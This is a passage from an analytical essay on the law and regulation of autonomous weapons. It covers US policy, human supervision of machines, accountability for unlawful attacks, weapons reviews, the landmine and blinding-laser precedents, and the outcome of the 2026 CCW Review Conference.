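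The United States set its own standard in Defense Department Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which required that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. The standard does not require a person to approve every attack, and the 2023 edition still covers weapons that need no human input after activation.

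In some respects the 2012 edition was stricter than the law. Without special approval from senior officials, supervised autonomous weapons could only defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and could not select people as targets. If a weapon could not finish within the time its commander intended, it had to stop or ask for instructions. In the invented case, this time limit would end the search after 40 minutes, but it would not save the bus. The directive is also only a policy, so the department can change it without consulting other countries.

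### How well people supervise machines

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller challenged the assumption that human control makes attacks more lawful. Heller is a professor at the University of Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. He argued that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and keeps anger out of the decision, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists.

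One of his examples is an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They took little account of how reliable their sources were and gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

Supervising a machine brings further problems. People tend to accept a computer's answer without checking it, even after being warned. Others distrust the computer when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Heller expected supervision to get harder as weapons became faster and attacked in swarms.

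He preferred "meaningful human certification", an idea he took from M. L. Cummings. Under this approach, people would have time before the battle to choose a lawful target or type of target and make sure the weapon could attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

This is a strong case against supervision that exists only on paper. It does not show that machines would do better, and Heller accepts that they may never comply with the law as well as soldiers do. The Vincennes computers got the altitude right, but measuring altitude is much easier than working out whether an aircraft is civilian. Certification also does not solve the problem of the bus. A calm commander at 06:00 cannot know about it, but a tired operator with a live picture at 06:30 might see it. An army could both certify the weapon and require approval for attacks near civilians.

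Heller also thought critics overrated compassion. He cited an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, and compassion does not help much if a soldier sincerely mistakes a farmer for a fighter. The objection he found most persuasive was that weapons which spare both soldiers and foreign civilians would make it easier for democracies to go to war. But the law of armed conflict does not regulate the decision to start a war.

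### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Suppose the weapon destroys the bus because of a fault. Heller and Human Rights Watch agree that the weapon itself cannot be guilty, because a crime requires a state of mind as well as an act.

The commander is guilty if he or she meant to kill the passengers. Schmitt and Thurnher added that anyone who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they mix with fighters commits the crime of indiscriminate attack. Their claim that existing law would punish any recklessness is too confident. As Heller notes, the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and recklessness is only sometimes enough under customary law. A commander who gambled on the road staying empty might escape conviction at that court.

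Human Rights Watch argued that command responsibility, the rule that makes superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, is poorly suited to these weapons. It reasoned that a faulty machine commits no crime, and its commander may have had no warning or means of stopping it. Heller accepted this, but pointed out that the doctrine still applies if a human subordinate misuses the weapon. Prosecutors would not have to identify the subordinate. In the Naser Orić case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need only show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

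Programmers are liable if they design the weapon to commit crimes. Schmitt and Thurnher thought the suggestion that liability went any further was spurious. Heller disagreed. He thought a court could convict a programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime if the programmer knew that the software confused police uniforms with military ones, and an officer who did not know this used it and killed policemen.

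Manufacturers would mainly face civil suits for compensation. Human Rights Watch observed that governments are largely immune from suits over their use of weapons, especially in combat abroad. In the United States, a contractor shares this immunity if it followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Victims who could sue despite these protections would still have to prove that a complex weapon was defective. A no-fault compensation scheme would remove that burden, but Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would adopt one, and such a scheme would not assign blame to anyone.

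Most of these obstacles also protect the makers and users of ordinary weapons. Heller therefore asked whether autonomous weapons would widen the existing gap. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Newton had defended similar latitude for honest judgments when he objected to a stricter test for seizing property. Protecting soldiers in this way means accepting that some wrongful deaths will go unpunished.

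The two cases are still not quite equal. A court can ask a soldier what he or she saw and believed, and an army can retrain or dismiss that soldier. A software fault may exist in every copy of a weapon and cause repeated deaths before anyone finds it. But the weapon's records may be better evidence than a soldier's memory, and a commander who uses the weapon again after a known failure cannot easily claim to have been unaware of the risk.

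Anderson and Waxman argued in 2013, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, that it would be wrong to give up real reductions in harm so that there is always a person to blame. That is reasonable if the reductions are real, but so far nobody has shown that they are. Anderson, Reisner and colleagues stressed that the law already binds whoever activates a weapon, and that it forbids using the weapon in situations it was not designed for. This would cover most careless launches but not unforeseen faults.

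### What a weapons review can catch

The weapons review that Newton took for granted is narrow in practice. It assesses whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, given its intended use. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, it generally does not cover proportionality or precautions, because these depend on the circumstances of each attack. They doubted that reviews would block autonomous weapons as a class. The tank hunter in the invented case could pass review for use in the desert, but that would not stop a commander from launching it beside a town.

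Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a weapons review process in 2016. No international body checks that states conduct reviews or obey the results, and no state was publicly known to have abandoned a weapon because it had failed one. Secrecy makes the lack of known cases hard to interpret, since a state that dropped a weapon would have no reason to announce it.

American practice is more demanding than most of this suggests. US policy calls for one legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and another before its use, and the 2012 directive also required tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Schmitt and Thurnher held that any significant modification requires a new review. For a weapon that runs on software, this could mean a new review after a major update, and it is unclear how lawyers would review a weapon that keeps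 learning after approval. Reviews can keep some bad weapons out of use, but they cannot replace rules about where and for how long a commander may deploy a lawful one.

### Evidence from the battlefield

Recent wars have not yet shown how well the law works in practice. Heller wrote that armies had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode to attack in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides had used such weapons in Ukraine. But he added in a note that it was unclear whether the drones used in Ukraine, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, had attacked autonomously, because a person normally supervises them. He also described the Lancet as attacking a preselected target, in which case a person chooses the target and the drone only carries out the attack.

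An investigator cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the strike. Anderson and colleagues similarly argued that a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one may have nearly identical hardware and software, and that the difference may lie in how an army trains its operators and how closely they watch the weapon. An investigator would probably need the army's own records to show that a machine chose the target.

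Software that recommends targets, such as the kind the United States reportedly used in Iran in 2026, raises a different legal problem. A person still approves each attack and can be held responsible for it, so the accountability gap is smaller. But the evidence that people accept a computer's answer without checking applies fully to this software, and someone who approves an attack in seconds may add very little judgment of their own.

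States have not agreed on whether the existing rules are enough. They were due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for a new instrument on autonomous weapons (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026).

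## Would a ban work?

Newton doubted that negotiations could produce a useful ban. He predicted that years of diplomacy would end in a "suboptimal negotiated text" that governments would apply only intermittently and that determined states and armed groups would undermine at will. A ban might even make matters worse, he thought, because anyone who ignored it would gain an advantage over those who obeyed it. He thought it might do little more than encourage research by those who care least about the law.

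Newton wrote that total bans have "never been wholly effective" by themselves, but the same is true of almost every law, including the ones he wanted to rely on instead. Militias that would ignore a ban also ignore the rule of distinction, and he did not conclude that the rule is useless. A ban could be worth having if fewer civilians died with it than without it, even if some states cheated.

### Drawing the line

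Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whose view of the law Newton had endorsed, gave separate reasons for expecting a ban to fail. They argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that autonomy arrives by degrees. They imagined a small robot that scouts ahead of infantry. At first it spots an enemy weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier stops it. The next fires by itself and needs permission only if the predicted civilian harm exceeds a set level. The enemy may then jam the radio link, which gives the army a reason to have the robot operate without the link. No single upgrade clearly turns the robot into a forbidden weapon, so states could agree to ban autonomous weapons without ever agreeing on which machines the ban covers.

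Human Rights Watch answered in 2016 that negotiators usually settle definitions last. The landmine treaty's drafters were still debating what counted as a mine at their final conference. That is a fair point about procedure, but a mine is much easier to recognise than a lack of human control. Law can draw a line across a continuum. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which Anderson and Waxman mention, banned some munitions weighing less than 400 grams. But no measure comparable to weight exists for how much judgment an operator exercises.

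The phrase "meaningful human control" may only hide the disagreement. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, expected the United States to say that its weapons were already under such control, and campaigners to say that no truly autonomous weapon ever could be. Other governments might endorse the phrase while developing the weapons in secret.

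They also worried that a ban would prevent armies from getting weapons that spare civilians, and that if it covered research too, nobody would learn what those weapons could have done. Human Rights Watch replied with the precautionary principle, which it took from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The principle says that states should not put off affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage because the science is uncertain. Human Rights Watch argued that nobody has proved whether engineers can solve the problems.

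Giving up a weapon that would save lives is also a serious harm, so precaution alone can't decide whether to ban autonomous weapons. But a ban may be easier to reverse, since states can amend a treaty more easily than they can persuade armies to give up a weapon they depend on. The loss might also be smaller than Anderson and Waxman feared. Human Rights Watch wanted to forbid research only if its sole possible use or its stated aim was an autonomous weapon, so an army could still develop software that recognises civilians and use it to warn a human gunner.

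Anderson and Waxman's most worrying prediction was that someone would eventually sell a machine that shoots at whoever is firing but cannot detect civilians. Such a weapon would be unlawful but much easier to build than a lawful one, and its probable buyers would be the least likely to honour a treaty. Human Rights Watch quoted an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". If they do, the case for a ban will be stronger, but universal compliance will be less likely.

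### Standards instead of a treaty

Instead of a ban, Anderson and Waxman proposed that the United States develop its own rules for designing, testing and using the weapons, explain the rules publicly, and work out common standards with its allies. These governments would then press others to adopt the same standards. The standards could be more specific than a treaty, for example about how reliably a weapon must recognise its target in tests. By 2017 the two professors accepted that a treaty might eventually be necessary, but only after "an extended period of gestation" within national armed forces. They thought negotiating too early would lock governments into rigid positions.

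Anderson and Waxman's proposal depends on openness, and they admitted that American officials would be inclined to secrecy. It also has to influence the same reluctant governments that a ban would. They hoped that shared standards would increase the political and diplomatic consequences of selling or using unlawful weapons. Human Rights Watch relied on much the same pressure when it argued that the stigma of a ban would restrain even states that never joined.

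The disagreement is therefore largely about which kind of rule creates more pressure. Human Rights Watch thought a simple prohibition would create more, because any use would be a violation, whereas under regulation someone would have to investigate each attack and argue about whether it met the conditions. It added that commanders who had the weapon might misuse it in desperate circumstances, and that a treaty could cover development and production, which the law of armed conflict mostly does not regulate. A simple prohibition is easier to enforce if observers can recognise the banned weapon, but they often could not tell from the wreckage whether a weapon was autonomous.

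Voluntary standards have met the same reluctance. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty governments endorsed it, but Russia and China did not.

### What happened with landmines

Newton's main evidence was the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. He wrote of a "minimal decline in landmine use worldwide" over two decades. His footnote cites a 2014 release by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, headed "Sharp Drop in Landmine Casualties". He noted its findings that deaths had fallen to their lowest level since counting began in 1999 and that 56 states still had active mines.

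Casualty and contamination figures do not measure how many new mines are being laid. Mines often kill or injure people decades after someone laid them, and land stays contaminated until deminers clear it. Even if every army had stopped laying mines in 1997, dozens of countries would still have been contaminated in 2014. Falling casualties do not prove that the treaty worked either, since clearance and warnings also save lives.

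The Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly survey, has better evidence on use. Its 2014 edition confirmed new mine-laying by only two governments, Syria's and Myanmar's, neither of which had joined the treaty. Some armed groups also laid mines. So Newton's claim of a minimal decline looks wrong for governments, at least up to the time he wrote.

The record since then supports his argument better. The Monitor counted about 3,300 casualties in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024, with the most in Myanmar and Syria. These totals include victims of improvised mines and of unexploded shells and bombs, so they do not measure how many mines armies lay. But Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since invading in 2022.

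In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for.

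Newton could reasonably say that he predicted this. Each of the five governments that left the landmine ban decided that it could not accept a restraint that its most likely enemy rejected. Still, they left openly, by the agreed procedure, after years of membership, and more than 150 states stayed. Governments seem to keep to the ban fairly well where their armies can do without mines, and much less well where they fear invasion. Large armies probably have more to gain from autonomous weapons than they had from landmines, so the comparison is discouraging for campaigners.

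The American record gives some support to the idea that stigma restrains states. The United States never joined the treaty, but it used hardly any antipersonnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991. In November 2024, however, it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

Newton also called improvised bombs the "functional equivalent" of landmines, which is only partly right. A homemade bomb that explodes when someone steps on it is a landmine under the treaty, but one that a watching fighter sets off by telephone is not. His underlying point is sound, because closing mine factories does not stop an armed group from making bombs out of ordinary materials. Similarly, a treaty might stop arms companies from selling autonomous drones but not a militia from adding targeting software to a commercial drone.

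### The ban on blinding lasers

Newton argued that law follows technology without mentioning the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, although it is part of the CCW, whose preamble he discussed. Human Rights Watch considered the protocol a model. It said states banned the lasers before anyone had begun to deploy them, and had many of the same worries about them as they now have about autonomous weapons.

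The protocol on blinding lasers shows that a preemptive ban is possible, even in a body that decides by consensus. But the ban is narrow, forbidding states only to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States may still develop such lasers, and armies may use other lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Governments also had plenty of substitutes for the weapon they gave up.

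The ban that campaigners proposed in 2013 was much wider than the protocol on blinding lasers. It would have covered development, and it concerned a way of operating many kinds of weapon, from drones to submarines. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that lasers and autonomous weapons differ, but argued that the case for a ban is stronger because autonomous weapons are revolutionary. That does make a ban more urgent, but it also means states would give up more by obeying one. The laser protocol would be a closer precedent for a narrow rule, such as a ban on machines designed to attack people.

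### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave states their best chance so far to begin negotiating a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate. They planned 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. Britain did not back the statement. Diplomats had been doubtful since at least September, when Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported on US and Russian resistance.

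Supporters of a treaty seem to have had a clear majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters halfway through the conference, though Jurist, a legal news service, described the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision.

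*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed over the last days of the talks. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of the account relies on reports of what delegates said behind closed doors. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer committed states to making it binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

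The conference ended that day, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward".

The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of armed conflict. Russia argued that existing law already governs the weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the demand for a protocol, and most participating governments agreed with them that existing rules were not designed for machines that choose targets.

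The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules. During the conference, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Afterwards, the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

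This outcome fits Newton's prediction of slow diplomacy and a weak text, and Anderson and Waxman's prediction that a treaty would do little to constrain the states most likely to develop the weapons. But much of the text's weakness came from the consensus rule, which let a few governments dilute a proposal that most of the others accepted. Campaigners could avoid that rule by seeking a treaty outside the CCW, as Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged. States discussed landmines and cluster munitions under the CCW before adopting separate treaties banning them. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could have stricter terms, but the United States and Russia would probably not join, so its effect on them would depend on stigma.

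### From a total ban to a mixture of rules

The proposal has changed since Newton wrote. In 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, demanded a comprehensive ban. Since about 2021 it has asked for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control. The treaty would regulate the rest so that people keep control over how armies use them. The campaign's petition still calls for "a treaty banning killer robots", a phrase that leaves out the proposed regulation.

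The Red Cross has recommended a similar combination since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects that are too unpredictable. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them.

This change answers some of the objections to a ban. Armies could keep their missile defences, which would probably make a treaty easier for many governments to accept. A weapon that attacks tanks in an empty desert might also be lawful if the commander limited where and for how long it operated. Newton's machine for pursuing Joseph Kony through the jungle would be unlawful because its target is a person.

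The change also brings back problems that Human Rights Watch identified in 2016, when it argued against regulation. Someone would have to check whether each use met the conditions, and armies would own weapons they could misuse. The line between people and objects is also not always clear, since a tank has a crew and a pickup truck may carry fighters, farmers or both.

"Preemptive" no longer describes a ban on autonomous weapons well. Defensive systems such as the American Patriot and Phalanx can already attack incoming missiles automatically while a person supervises, and the Harpy was in use by 2013. The evidence about weapons that attack people is weaker. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target by itself. Activists cited in ABC News'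 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies have deployed drones that can strike independently in a few conflicts, but not widely.

If the activists are right, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons that target people before their first use, though a ban could still come before they are widely used. Landmines would then be a closer precedent than blinding lasers, because states would be giving up a weapon that some armies already had.
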